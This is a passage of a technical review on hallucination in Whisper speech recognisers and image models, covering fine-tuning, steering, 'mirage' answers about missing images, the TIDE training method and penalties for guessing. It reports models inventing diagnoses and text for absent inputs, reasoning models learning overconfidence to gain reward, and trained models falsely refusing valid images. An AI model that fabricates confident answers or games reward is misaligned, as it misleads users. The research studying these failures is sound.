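Training on blank clips can make a recogniser write words less often when nobody speaks, but it may also make it miss more speech. Mesolitica trained the Malay model in Zolkepli's comparison on a large block of AudioSet data that included 13,400 noise clips. Zolkepli compares the model with large-v3, but Mesolitica built it from Whisper turbo, which has four decoder layers instead of 32. Turbo wrote words on 80.7% of the non-speech clips and recovered 68.0% of the spoken phrases, while the Malay model wrote words on 9.3% of the clips and recovered 41.1% of the phrases.

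Zolkepli concludes that the model became less likely to write anything at all, rather than learning to recognise silence. This explains why it omitted so much repeated speech, but the effect was not uniform. A model that wrote less on all audio would also have done badly on speech mixed with noise. This model's word error rate there was 25.6%, leaving out the roughly 1% of clips where it looped, compared with 34.5% for large-v3 on the full set.

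The reluctance might arise because raising the probability of the end token on every input lowers the loss on blank clips and is easier to learn than telling noise from speech. Only spoken clips in the training data penalise this shortcut. Zolkepli's remedy is to add clips in which somebody really says the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. If "thank you for watching" is the correct transcript for some clips and an empty transcript is correct for others, the model has to use the audio to tell them apart.

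Zolkepli began with a list of 40,891 invented phrases in 100 languages. Most came from the experiments of Barański and colleagues, and some from the lists NVIDIA had used to filter Granary. Zolkepli kept only the 3,882 phrases that had appeared at least twice, because the rest were often garbled fragments, and used speech synthesis programs to turn them into audio. For 33 languages, the first program had effectively one voice, so the model could have learned how one speaker says "thank you" rather than the phrase itself. Zolkepli therefore added other voices in 26 languages. Clips were kept only if Whisper large-v3 could recover the phrase from them, which left 22,845 for training and 6,267 for testing, in 83 languages.

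The experiment compared two training sets that differed only in whether they included the 22,845 spoken phrases. Both contained the blank clips, 5,801 clips of Malay speech, and 2,514 clips of something repeated a known number of times. Zolkepli trained large-v3 on each set in 33 ways, giving 33 matched pairs. For three pairs, Zolkepli adjusted all the model's weights. The other 30 used low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights fixed and add the product of two small trained matrices to them. Zolkepli varied the rank (which determines the size of those matrices), the learning rate (which sets the size of each adjustment), and the parts of the network that received adapters.

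The main test of whether the models stayed quiet used 4,421 real recordings without a voice. In 31 of the 33 pairs, adding the phrases reduced the share of these recordings on which the model wrote words, with a median difference of 11.8 percentage points. In 32 pairs, it also raised the share of spoken phrases the model recovered, by a median of 18.6 points. Zolkepli's best model wrote words on 1 of 42 room-tone clips, compared with 26 for large-v3. It wrote words on 47.8% of the voice-free recordings, down from 99.9%, and recovered 82.7% of the phrases, up from 69.8%.

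Large-v3's 99.9% is partly an artefact, because Zolkepli had used that model to find recordings that caused failures. The improvement over large-v3 therefore looks larger than it would on ordinary noise. The comparison within each pair is more reliable, since both models started from large-v3 and were tested on the same recordings.

The adapters' placement mattered more than their size. Each layer of Whisper has attention weights, which combine information from different positions, and feed-forward weights, which process each position separately. When the training set included the spoken phrases, models with adapters on both kinds of weights wrote less on voice-free recordings than models with adapters on attention alone, in all 15 comparisons. Adapters on both kinds with 14.4 million trainable numbers reduced words on these recordings to 69.5%, while attention adapters with 62.9 million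 reduced them only to 89.6%. Without the phrases, adding feed-forward adapters made no consistent difference.

Final loss was a poor guide to model quality. Among the adapter runs, the median final loss was 0.322 without the phrases and 0.621 with them, yet the models trained with the phrases were better. An empty transcript is easy to predict, so a training set full of blank clips has a low average loss whatever else the model learns. Too high a learning rate can also make the training data look faulty. In an early attempt at a higher rate, training on a blank-heavy set broke down, and the resulting model wrote words on every silent clip. When Zolkepli lowered the rate, training on the same data went normally.

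### Blank clips or spoken phrases?

The best model comes from one of the two pairs in which training on the spoken phrases made invented text more common. The other model in that pair, trained without the phrases, wrote words on only 15.0% of the voice-free recordings. The table compares this pair with one that has smaller adapters and the same learning rate.

| Model | Words on voice-free recordings | Spoken phrases recovered | Word error rate, English audiobooks | Mean character error rate, 58 languages |
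|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% | 0.305 |
| Rank 64, without phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% | 0.680 |
| Rank 64, with phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% | 0.398 |
| Rank 16, without phrases | 97.9% | 58.5% | 3.6% | 0.537 |
| Rank 16, with phrases | 61.1% | 81.0% | 3.5% | 0.385 |

Zolkepli says that the model reached 15.0% by leaving out speech as well, which its low phrase recovery supports. The paper then sets aside every pair in which either model had an English word error rate above 4.0%, on the grounds that nobody would use such a model. In the 30 pairs that remain, the version with the phrases always writes words on fewer of the voice-free recordings. But the cut-off also excludes the paper's own best model, which has an error rate of 4.1%, as does the other model in its pair. Among the models that meet the cut-off, the best choice is the rank-16 model with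 the phrases. It still writes words on 61.1% of the voice-free recordings, but it recovers 81.0% of the phrases and is as accurate as large-v3 on English audiobooks.

The paper also acknowledges the method's other drawback, a rise in multilingual error from 0.305 to 0.398, and notes that all its fine-tuned models did worse than the original on this measure.

It is unclear whether the spoken phrases caused the improvement, because removing them also changes the balance of the training set. Both versions contain 27,868 blank clips, which make up 77% of the set without the phrases and 47% of the set with them. Zolkepli calls this shift "the mechanism" and so does not try to separate it from the effect of the phrases.

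One can estimate the effect of the shift by itself. There are 3.35 blank clips for every spoken one without the phrases, and 0.89 with them. If a model's tendency to stop followed these odds, training without the phrases would make the odds of an empty transcript about 3.7 times as high as training with them. Borodin and colleagues tested this kind of dependence by training the output weights of Whisper's end token on sets with between 10% and 90% non-speech. The end token's score rose further relative to those of ordinary words as the share of blank clips grew. Averaged over six sizes of Whisper, the effect was 1.29 times as strong on a logarithmic scale as the simple rule predicts (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.65), which would make the 3.7-fold difference 5.5-fold.

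The models trained without the phrases saw more blank clips, about 12,300 of the 16,000 in each run, compared with about 7,600 for the models trained with phrases. That balance alone should have made the models trained without phrases less likely to write words when nobody spoke. Yet they wrote words on more of the voice-free recordings in 31 of the 33 pairs, so the balance cannot explain the reduction in invented text. It could explain at least part of the gain in phrase recovery, because a model that sees fewer blank clips has less reason to drop speech.

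It is also unclear whether the added clips had to contain those particular phrases. The synthetic clips also added dozens of languages and many more short utterances to a set whose only other speech was Malay or deliberately repetitive. Zolkepli did not run the obvious control of adding 22,845 ordinary short clips in the same languages. There is slight evidence that ordinary speech might help. Mesolitica's model had written nothing for 58.0% of the clips with repeated speech, but that figure never exceeded 0.6% in Zolkepli's own 66 runs, even without the spoken phrases, presumably because both training sets included clips of repeated speech. It may be enough to include examples of whatever speech the model would otherwise drop.

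The test phrases behind the recovery figures come from the same list and the same speech synthesisers as the training phrases, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with artificial voices, as Zolkepli acknowledges. It is not known whether the model would recover "thanks for watching" 81% of the time when a real person says it.

### Changing less of the model

If training on blank clips makes a model drop speech, one response is to train only a small part of the model. Wang and colleagues tried this with Whisper large-v3. Each of its 32 decoder layers has 20 attention heads, which determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. They switched off the same-numbered head in every layer, one number at a time from 0 to 19, and measured how often the model still wrote something for the 8,732 city noises in UrbanSound8K. Switching off heads 1, 6 and 11 together cut this rate from 99.97%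 to 24.10%, but raised the word error rate on clear audiobook readings from 2.12% to 3.57%.

They then switched these heads back on and retrained only them, on 105 hours of noise and music with empty transcripts. After five passes through the data, the model, called Calm-Whisper, wrote something on 15.51% of the city noises, and its word error rate on the readings was 2.19%. Invented outputs longer than five tokens fell from 742 to 91. When they retrained the whole decoder on the same data, the model wrote almost nothing over noise, but its word error rate on speech was 100%.

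Retraining so little of the model evidently protected its knowledge of speech, but it is less clear that these heads are special. The "three heads" are really 96 of the decoder's 640, three in each layer, grouped by number even though a head's number has no meaning across layers. Wang and colleagues did not retrain heads with three other numbers for comparison, and they chose the heads using the same city noises they used for the final test. Borodin and colleagues ran a control of this kind on a different part of Whisper and found that a random selection of the same number of weights could also suppress invented text, though how much this harmed speech recognition varied. Zolkepli found that attention adapters barely reduce the text the model invents, which also fits poorly with Calm-Whisper's success, but the two studies used different training data, learning rates and test recordings.

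Distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher, addresses noisy speech more than silence. Tripathi, Menon and colleagues (2025), in *Listen Like a Teacher*, gave the teacher a clean recording and the student the same recording with noise added. They trained the student to minimise a sum of four terms:

Total loss = 0.8 × encoder difference + decoder difference + attention difference + transcription loss

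The first two terms measure the difference in direction between the student's internal vectors and the teacher's, and the third compares which parts of the audio the two models attend to. The fourth is the ordinary loss on the transcript. The researchers added a module to the student's encoder that combines information from its early, middle and final layers. As in CrisperWhisper, 1% of the training clips were pure noise with an empty transcript.

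Averaged over clean speech and five levels of noise, the student had a lower word error rate than a Whisper small model fine-tuned on the same noisy data. The rate fell from 12.46% to 8.56% in English, from 21.44% to 18.61% in Hindi and from 63.42% to 57.40% in Arabic. Accuracy on clean speech also improved slightly. Much of the gain came from the new encoder module. In Hindi, with noise ten times as powerful as the speech, the module alone lowered the error rate from 42.77% to 40.74%, imitation alone lowered it to 42.46%, and the two together lowered it to 38.13%. The module also increased peak memory use from 1.5 to 2.6 gigabytes.

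Tripathi and colleagues describe these results as a reduction in hallucination, but they did not test the model on recordings without speech. Their method may even encourage guessing, because the student must reproduce the full transcript when the noise is up to six times as powerful as the speech. It can get an inaudible word right only by inferring it from context. Correct inferences improve the word error rate, but they require the model to fill gaps instead of leaving them.

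Two other methods leave the weights alone and alter the model's internal vectors while it runs. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found the directions they subtract from the decoder with a singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions of variation in a set of vectors. They applied it to the differences between clips with invented text and clips left blank, and kept the top four. If the rows of a matrix B are these directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others, the method replaces the vector h at layer 28 with

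h − (hBᵀ)B

which removes the part of h that lies along them. This raises the no-speech score on noise, and Whisper's usual rule then discards the segment. The milder, gated version makes the change only if a first, normal pass gives a no-speech score of at least 0.05.

Aparin and colleagues intervened earlier, in the encoder. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a vector with a few active features out of many thousands. A classifier identified the ten features most closely tied to invented text, and they shifted those features. This made Chinese transcription much worse, raising the character error rate on one test from 9.29% to 42.87%, partly because the autoencoder had not been trained on Chinese.

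All of these methods except distillation have results for Whisper large-v3 on the same city noises and the same clear audiobook readings:

| Method | What it changes | Clips with invented text | Word error rate on speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm-Whisper | Weights of three head numbers | 99.97% → 15.51% | 2.12% → 2.19% |
| Encoder steering | Ten features in the last encoder layer | 95.98% → 30.68% | 2.11% → 2.38% |
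| Projection, always on | Four directions in one decoder layer | 76.08% → 0.87% | 4.06% → 12.95% |
| Projection, gated | The same, on suspicious clips only | 76.08% → 2.74% | 4.06% → 6.17% |

The starting points differ because the teams counted and filtered outputs differently, so changes within a row are more informative than comparisons between rows. Calm-Whisper loses the least accuracy. Projection removes the most invented text, but much of its added error comes from whole readings that the software rejected as silence. Projection is also hard to justify where a developer can run a voice activity detector. In Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's own tests, a detector removed nearly as much invented text as gated projection without rejecting any readings.

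Calm-Whisper's small loss of accuracy on audiobook readings may understate how much worse it has become at transcribing short speech. The readings are long and clear, so even a model that has become too ready to stop will usually transcribe them. In Zolkepli's training runs without the spoken phrases, the models in the 30 pairs that met the accuracy cut-off had word error rates of 3.3% to 3.6% on the readings, almost the same as large-v3's 3.5%. Yet they recovered only 53.5% to 60.2% of the short spoken phrases, down from 69.8%. Wang and colleagues also trained Calm-Whisper on blank clips alone, and nobody has reported how often it misses a real "thank you".

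## Training image models to decline when the picture is blank, missing or wrong

A speech recogniser that receives only silence has only its language prior to rely on. An image model usually also receives a question, which often indicates what the picture should contain. Someone who asks "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" has told the model that there is an X-ray and that a bone is broken, so the model can write a convincing answer even if the file never arrived.

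Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) named this failure in *Mirage*. In a mirage, a model describes an image it was never given and expresses no doubt about having seen it. This differs from an ordinary hallucination, in which the model adds false details to a real image. A mirage can be correct. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six widely used benchmarks, four leading models kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy, so a high score does not prove that a model used the images.

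### Questions about pictures nobody sent

To measure how often mirages occur, Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions in 20 categories, including retinal photographs, circuit diagrams, number plates and crowds. They gave the questions to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 without the pictures and without mentioning that any were missing. GPT-5 also classified the answers, counting each as a mirage unless the answer mentioned the missing picture or expressed uncertainty. On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time.

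When asked to transcribe a handwritten note that was not provided, Gemini 3 Pro returned a reminder to check the expiry date on the milk, and a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro returned an apology for not being strong enough. Gemini 3 Pro also supplied a Texas number plate, BYR 3342. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each listed the textbook features of the tissue it named.

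The wording of the prompt strongly affected how often models answered as if a picture were present. An instruction common in model testing, to base statements on the visual evidence, raised that rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. Consumer chat applications detected the missing picture more often than developer interfaces did, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" removed most of that advantage. A program that writes such a line automatically and then fails to attach the file would cause the same problem.

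Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, with no image attached. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but responses naming a disease outnumbered them. Many of the diseases named need urgent attention, including melanoma, other cancers and a severe type of heart attack. The prompt stated that one image was attached and required a final diagnosis, which probably made the model less likely to decline. The experiment is better evidence of what the model invents than of how often it would invent a diagnosis for a patient.

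AI companies run similar tests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes one that removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers. The company's o3 model still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

The improvement did not last. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later, GPT-5.1 attempted an answer to about 34% of such questions. GPT-5.2 attempted 54% when the prompt was lenient about the form of the answer and 88.8% when it was strict. OpenAI may have changed the test after the earlier 9% result, so that figure and the 34% are not strictly comparable, but it used the same test for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

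OpenAI attributes part of the increase to prompts that make strict demands, such as "Only output an integer", because a model can't report a missing chart without breaking the instruction. That explains the gap between GPT-5.2's two scores, but not the 20-point rise in the lenient score or why strict demands had made no difference to GPT-5.1. Developers can avoid this conflict by allowing a value such as "none" wherever they ask for a number.

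The baseline safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) measure deception in typical conversations and do not include the deleted charts. The card does report that GPT-5.4 is worse than GPT-5.2 at asking for information that may be missing from health conversations. Anthropic tests whether its models invent content when inputs are missing, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

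### Why ordinary training allows mirages

In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) trace mirages to two features of how developers train image models. One is that ignoring the image may add very little to a model's loss. The loss on each answer is −ln(p), as in speech recognition.

Suppose that a training set asks "Is there a fracture?" about many X-rays and that the answer is yes 90% of the time. A model that never looks at the X-rays does best by always giving "yes" a probability of 0.9. Its loss is −ln(0.9), or 0.105, when the answer is yes and −ln(0.1), or 2.303, when the answer is no. The average is

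0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325 nats

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. A model that read every X-ray perfectly would have a loss of zero. Looking at the picture can therefore lower the loss by at most 0.325 nats, and by less if some of the X-rays are unclear.

In general, let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. The lowest average loss a model can reach without the image is the entropy H(A | Q), which measures how uncertain the answer is once the question is known. With the image, it is H(A | Q, V). Ignoring the image costs the difference:

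H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which is how much information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. For yes/no questions with evenly split answers, it is at most 0.693 nats. For a random six-digit invoice number, it can reach 13.8 nats, so training pushes a model much harder to read invoices than to look at X-rays.

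The same reasoning should apply to each token in a transcription. A model that has written "Yours sinc" can finish the word almost as well without looking at the rest of it, but looking helps a great deal with the signature underneath.

Asadi and colleagues showed that a model can score well on an image benchmark using only the text of the questions. They trained a small language model that cannot process images on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outscored all the leading image models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

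Ahmed and colleagues compared five models with and without images on ten sets of questions. On scanned documents, average accuracy was 12% without the image and 89% with it. On expert-level medical questions, it was 41% without the image and 43% with it. The models flagged a missing image on 43% of the document questions but only 3% of the medical ones. This gap is consistent with training having taught the models to rely on images only where images help, but question format may explain much of it. The medical questions are multiple-choice, while nearly all the document questions are open-ended. When multiple-choice and open-ended questions were examined separately, the link between needing the image and flagging its absence was close to zero in both groups.

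Ordinary training sets also pair every question with a relevant image, so the training loss does not depend on what the model writes about a blank or unrelated one. Two models could have identical losses even if one always declined in such cases and the other always invented an answer. More data of the same kind would not distinguish them. Whisper's training data had a similar gap because it included so few silent clips with empty transcripts.

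It is less certain how a model arrives at a particular answer when the picture is missing. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that it answers as if it had averaged over all the images that would plausibly accompany the question. People tend to photograph and collect noteworthy things, so the pictures of moles in a training set would include many suspicious ones, and a model without a picture would be inclined to answer "melanoma". This fits the alarming diagnoses that Asadi and colleagues found, but it is an assumption in the theory that nobody has tested directly. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) propose two kinds of mirage, neither of which ordinary training penalises. Some come straight from patterns in the text, while in others the model forms an internal representation of a picture that isn't there.

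The theory also covers only training on fixed answers. OpenAI also trains its reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, and says that such models may learn to sound overconfident because that earns a higher reward.

### How TIDE works

Ahmed and colleagues' remedy is Training with Informative-Divergence Evidence (TIDE). Its contrast stage trains the model to match questions with the right images, and its decline stage trains it to refuse when the image is blank or wrong.

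The contrast stage changes only the projector, a small network that converts the image encoder's output into vectors the language model can use. For each question, the software compares five candidates: the correct image, a wrong image of the same kind, a wrong image of another kind, and the correct images for two other questions. It gives candidate k a score s_k according to how closely the image's vector points in the same direction as the question's. With the correct image as candidate 0, the loss is

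−ln [ exp(s_0 / 0.2) / (exp(s_0 / 0.2) + … + exp(s_4 / 0.2)) ]

If the model cannot tell the images apart, each gets a fifth of the total and the loss is ln 5, or 1.61. The loss falls towards zero as the correct image's score rises above the others. This stage does not use the answers to the questions.

In the decline stage, Ahmed and colleagues froze the projector and trained low-rank adapters on the language model's attention weights. They used 3,000 questions and showed each one with four different inputs. Take a question about the total on an invoice:

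| Input | What the model should write |
|---|---|
| The right invoice | The total |
| A black image | That it can't answer because the image is blank |
| Another invoice | That the image doesn't show what the question asks about |
| A photograph of a street | The same sentence as for the other invoice |

The four inputs count equally in the loss. The question is the same each time, so the model has to use the image to decide whether to decline. Declining is the correct response in three quarters of the examples. Blank clips made up about the same share of the training set that led Zolkepli's speech models to drop real phrases. Ahmed and colleagues report that their results were stable when they varied the sampling ratio.

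### Fewer mirages, more refusals

The researchers applied this recipe unchanged to ten open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. They trained three of the models more than once with different random seeds, which gave 15 trained versions. They tested each version on 1,000 new questions from ten sources, including chest X-rays, pathology slides, documents and video frames, again with four inputs per question.

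GPT-5.5 judged the answers using a caption for every image the tested model was shown. An answer to a blank or wrong image counted as a mirage unless it acknowledged the problem or described what the wrong image showed. An answer that described the missing subject as if it were present always counted as a mirage. The mirage rate, the share of blank and wrong images that led to a mirage, was between 45.0% and 88.2% for the original models and between 2.9% and 18.1% after training. It fell for all 15 versions.

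The results varied greatly with the type of input. These are the averages over four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

| Error | Original model | After TIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Mirage on a blank image | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Mirage on a wrong image of another kind | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Mirage on a wrong image of the same kind | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| False abstention on the right image | 2.6% | 14.8% |

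More than two thirds of the total reduction for this model came from blank images. The blanks in the test were completely black, which a few lines of code can detect without any training. A wrong image of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray, is more dangerous because nothing about it looks wrong. The trained model still gave a mirage for nearly one in four of these, and they caused the most mirages after training on all 15 versions.

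How much a wrong image matters in transcription depends on the request. If a user asks for the text of a page, any page of text is valid input, and the model should transcribe it. If a user asks for the total on a particular customer's invoice, the model has to notice when the invoice is someone else's.

GPT-5.5's verdicts match human judgement only moderately well. Two people labelled 420 answers without knowing which model had written them, and a third settled their disagreements. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-5.5 scored 0.63 against the final labels, while the two people scored 0.71 against each other. GPT-5.5 flagged 96% of the answers that people considered mirages, but people agreed with only about 60% of its flags. It therefore overestimates the mirage rate both before and after training. One run of TIDE reduced Qwen's mirage rate from 39.4% to 11.8%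 by the human labels, and from 44.8% to 13.9% by GPT-5.5's. The labellers disagreed on a third of the same-kind wrong images they checked, so the figures for those images are the least certain.

The drawback of TIDE is false abstention, where the model declines questions that came with the right image. The rate varied widely between runs of the same recipe, from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four Qwen runs. One run of another model, InternVL3-8B, declined 44.3% of these questions. That run also had the lowest mirage rate in the study, 2.9%, but its accuracy on valid images fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

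The trade-off is clearest on 288 test questions that the researchers had never used or inspected in earlier work:

| Model and seed | Mirage rate | False abstention | Accuracy on the right image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, seed 0 | 8.8% | 2.8% | 55.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, seed 3 | 7.9% | 4.5% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, seed 1 | 3.9% | 11.5% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, seed 2 | 2.5% | 18.8% | 50.0% |
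| Gemma-3-12B, seed 0 | 7.4% | 3.1% | 56.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B, seed 1 | 2.8% | 13.9% | 52.1% |
| InternVL3-8B, seed 0 | 7.9% | 4.5% | 52.1% |
| InternVL3-8B, seed 1 | 2.0% | 31.6% | 40.3% |

For each model, every run with fewer mirages also had more false abstentions and fewer correct answers. The runs seem to differ mainly in how readily the model declines, and less in how well it can tell a right image from a wrong one. Ahmed and colleagues could adjust this readiness after training by changing the logit of the token that begins a refusal. In one Qwen run, this cut false abstention from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised the mirage rate from 6.0% to 10.3%. The mirage rates of two runs had differed by 8.1 percentage points, but they differed by at most 2.7 when compared at equal rates of false abstention. Developers who use this method should therefore choose the balance between mirages and false abstentions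 instead of leaving it to the random seed.

Qwen's accuracy on the right images was about the same before training (47.0%) and after (45.7% to 52.6%), even though the trained model declined more often. This is partly because the decline stage also trains the model on correct answers to similar questions. In a separate set of tests, an adapter trained only on those answers reached 56.2%, compared with 51.8% for one trained on all four inputs, so learning to decline reduced accuracy somewhat.

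TIDE also made Qwen much less sensitive to the kind of instruction that seems to have made GPT-5.2 do worse. Requiring a direct answer with no explanation doubled the original model's mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%, but raised the trained model's only from 13.9% to 15.6%. In a pilot on 100 questions, Ahmed and colleagues found that an instruction to rely on visual evidence made mirages less common, although it had made them more common in tests by Asadi and colleagues. The pilot used a small open model and black images, while the earlier tests used large commercial models and no images, so a prompt may not have the same effect everywhere.

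Larger models still need this training. The original Qwen models had mirage rates of 45.0% at 7 billion parameters, 38.6% at 32 billion and 28.1% at 72 billion, and TIDE reduced the rates of the two larger models to about 10%. On the 7-billion-parameter model, a separate detector that checks whether the image fits the question reduced mirages about as much as TIDE did, but resulted in fewer correct answers.

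### Which parts of the training matter

Ahmed and colleagues prove a theorem about contrast training, but it does not apply to the contrast they used. The theorem scores an image by how much it raises the probability of the correct answer compared with a blank:

ln p(answer | question, image) − ln p(answer | question, blank)

A model that ignores images gives every candidate the same score, so its contrast loss cannot fall below ln K for K candidates. Ahmed and colleagues show that such a model cannot be the best solution when this loss is added to the ordinary loss, provided the images carry some information about the answers. The contrast stage in TIDE instead compares the directions of vectors and does not use the answers.

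In an earlier experiment, the researchers trained a model with the contrast from the theorem, and the share of answers that showed no doubt about a blank or wrong image fell only from 75.9% to 71.8%. The algebra suggests that the drop was small because the blank term is the same for all the candidates. It cancels when the software compares them, so training never affects what the model writes about a blank image. A model that uses the images it is given can still invent one when none is there.

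The contrast stage in TIDE may not contribute much either. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the decline stage alone gave a mirage rate of 6.1% with 22.2% false abstention. Using both stages left the mirage rate almost unchanged at 6.0% and raised false abstention to 29.2%. On MMStar, a benchmark from outside the study, the mirage rate was somewhat lower with both stages (5.2%) than with the decline stage alone (7.3%), and the original model's was 38.0%. Ahmed and colleagues did not test the decline stage alone on the other nine models, so it is unclear whether the contrast stage is worth adding to them.

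The contrast stage alone did not solve the problem. It raised Qwen's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6% by the judge's count. In the smaller human-labelled sample, the rate was 34.8%, slightly below the original model's 39.4%. The results differ partly because the judge counted garbled answers as mirages and the labellers did not. On Qwen, running the contrast stage after the decline stage changed the image vectors that the adapters had learned to respond to, and the model went back to answering questions about wrong images. On five of the 15 trained versions, however, this order gave a lower mirage rate than running the contrast stage first.

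The decline stage has better experimental support, because Ahmed and colleagues retrained its adapter on several alternative sets of examples. All of these results are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Training examples | Mirage rate | False abstention | Accuracy on the right image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.7% | 1.6% | 49.0% |
| Right, blank and two kinds of wrong image | 6.1% | 22.2% | 51.8% |
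| Unanswerable questions about the right image | 77.3% | 0.4% | 56.8% |
| Questions with false premises about the right image | 73.9% | 1.4% | 54.0% |
| Wrong images chosen at random | 5.8% | 24.0% | 48.4% |
| One refusal sentence for every case | 5.5% | 24.4% | 50.9% |

Teaching the model to refuse in general did not work. For this control, the researchers kept the training examples with the right image and swapped those with a blank or wrong image for unanswerable questions. The model could learn to spot such questions without checking whether the image was relevant, and the test questions were all reasonable. Its mirage rate was 77.3%, higher than the original model's. The refusal examples did help a little, since the adapter trained only on correct answers, which is the fairer comparison, had a rate of 96.4%. Two further seeds gave rates of 77.3% to 80.7%. LRV-Instruction, an existing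 training set whose questions mention objects that aren't in the picture, did little better.

Random wrong images, on the other hand, led to about the same mirage rate as carefully chosen ones. On same-kind images, the rate was 16.2% with random examples and 17.0% with chosen ones, a difference well within chance, though accuracy was 3.4 points lower with random images. The random set would still have included some difficult pairs, such as two similar X-rays, because with ten sources of roughly equal size, about one random image in ten comes from the same source as the question. Developers who already have questions and images can therefore make usable examples by shuffling them. A shuffled image is unlikely to answer the question by chance, and when Ahmed and colleagues audited their 3,000 same-kind pairs, they found only two in which the wrong image plausibly did.

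The wording of the refusal also made no measurable difference, but the test was narrow. The researchers replaced separate sentences for blank and wrong images, which began with the same words, with a single sentence for both. They did not try a short gap mark such as "[no image]", which would probably work too, since the model would still have to make the same decision.

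## Rewarding a mark over a bad guess for single words and characters

TIDE trains a model to decide once per picture whether to answer or decline. When input is partly readable, the model has to decide whether to write each word or letter or mark it as unreadable. Developers can influence these decisions by giving different rewards for right words, wrong words and marks. The sizes of the rewards determine how sure the model must be for a guess to earn more reward on average than a mark.

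### When guessing pays

Suppose a doctor says "take fifteen milligrams of morphine daily" and a cough partly covers "fifteen". The model's best guess is "fifteen", which has a probability p of being right. Under word error rate, leaving the word out counts as one error, the same as getting it wrong, while guessing adds 1 − p errors on average. Guessing therefore gives a better expected score than leaving the word out, even if p is only 0.02.

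This holds only where someone certainly spoke. If there is a 60% chance that the sound was a word, leaving it out adds 0.6 errors on average. A guess with a 30% overall chance of being right adds 0.7, because inserting a word where there was none also counts as an error. Outputting nothing can therefore give a lower word error rate than guessing when it is unclear whether anyone spoke.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument about language models that answer questions. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess might be right, so it has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Developers compare models on these benchmarks, so they tend to prefer the ones that guess. *The Missing "I Don't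 Know"* (2026) adds that the incentive to guess becomes direct when developers also use a benchmark as a training reward, as some do with the maths test GSM8K.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is an old one from school exams, a penalty for wrong answers. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t), where t is a number between 0 and 1. The expected score of a guess is then

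p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. That makes t the *break-even confidence*, the probability of being right above which guessing pays better than abstaining. A penalty of 1 puts it at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. If a developer scored the morphine sentence this way, word by word and with a penalty of 9, a transcript with "fifty" would get 5 − 9 = −4 points. One with a gap mark would get 5.

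### Does it help to state the penalty?

Kalai and colleagues want the test to state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that the model can guess when the penalty is low and abstain when it is high. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of the paper, tried this on four leading models of late 2025. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, each would have scored higher by never answering.

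The researchers also tested having the model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score on ordinary accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, but raised its score with a stated penalty of 1 from 0.46 to 0.55. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a change that made the model more reliable.

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) doubts that a model that abstains more is following the stated rule. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the option to abstain and ignoring the threshold.

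Moon also tested whether the models hardly responded to the threshold only because they couldn't judge their own accuracy. Moon showed them an answer, told them how likely it was to be right, and asked whether to give it or abstain. Their choices still hardly depended on the threshold, scoring 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means following it exactly. These models were small, and the larger ones that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond somewhat.

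A transcription model like Whisper does not follow written instructions, so its developers have to build the threshold into the training reward or apply it to the output afterwards. Building it in means choosing one threshold for every user, which may be less of a drawback than it sounds. Moon cites earlier work in which models trained for a single penalty did better at high penalties than an external threshold did, while one model trained to handle many penalties responded to them only weakly.

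### A score for transcripts with gaps

The rule from Kalai and colleagues treats each answer as a unit, but a transcript is a sequence in which one mark may replace several words. Huang and colleagues designed their Reliability-Aware Score (RAS) for this case:

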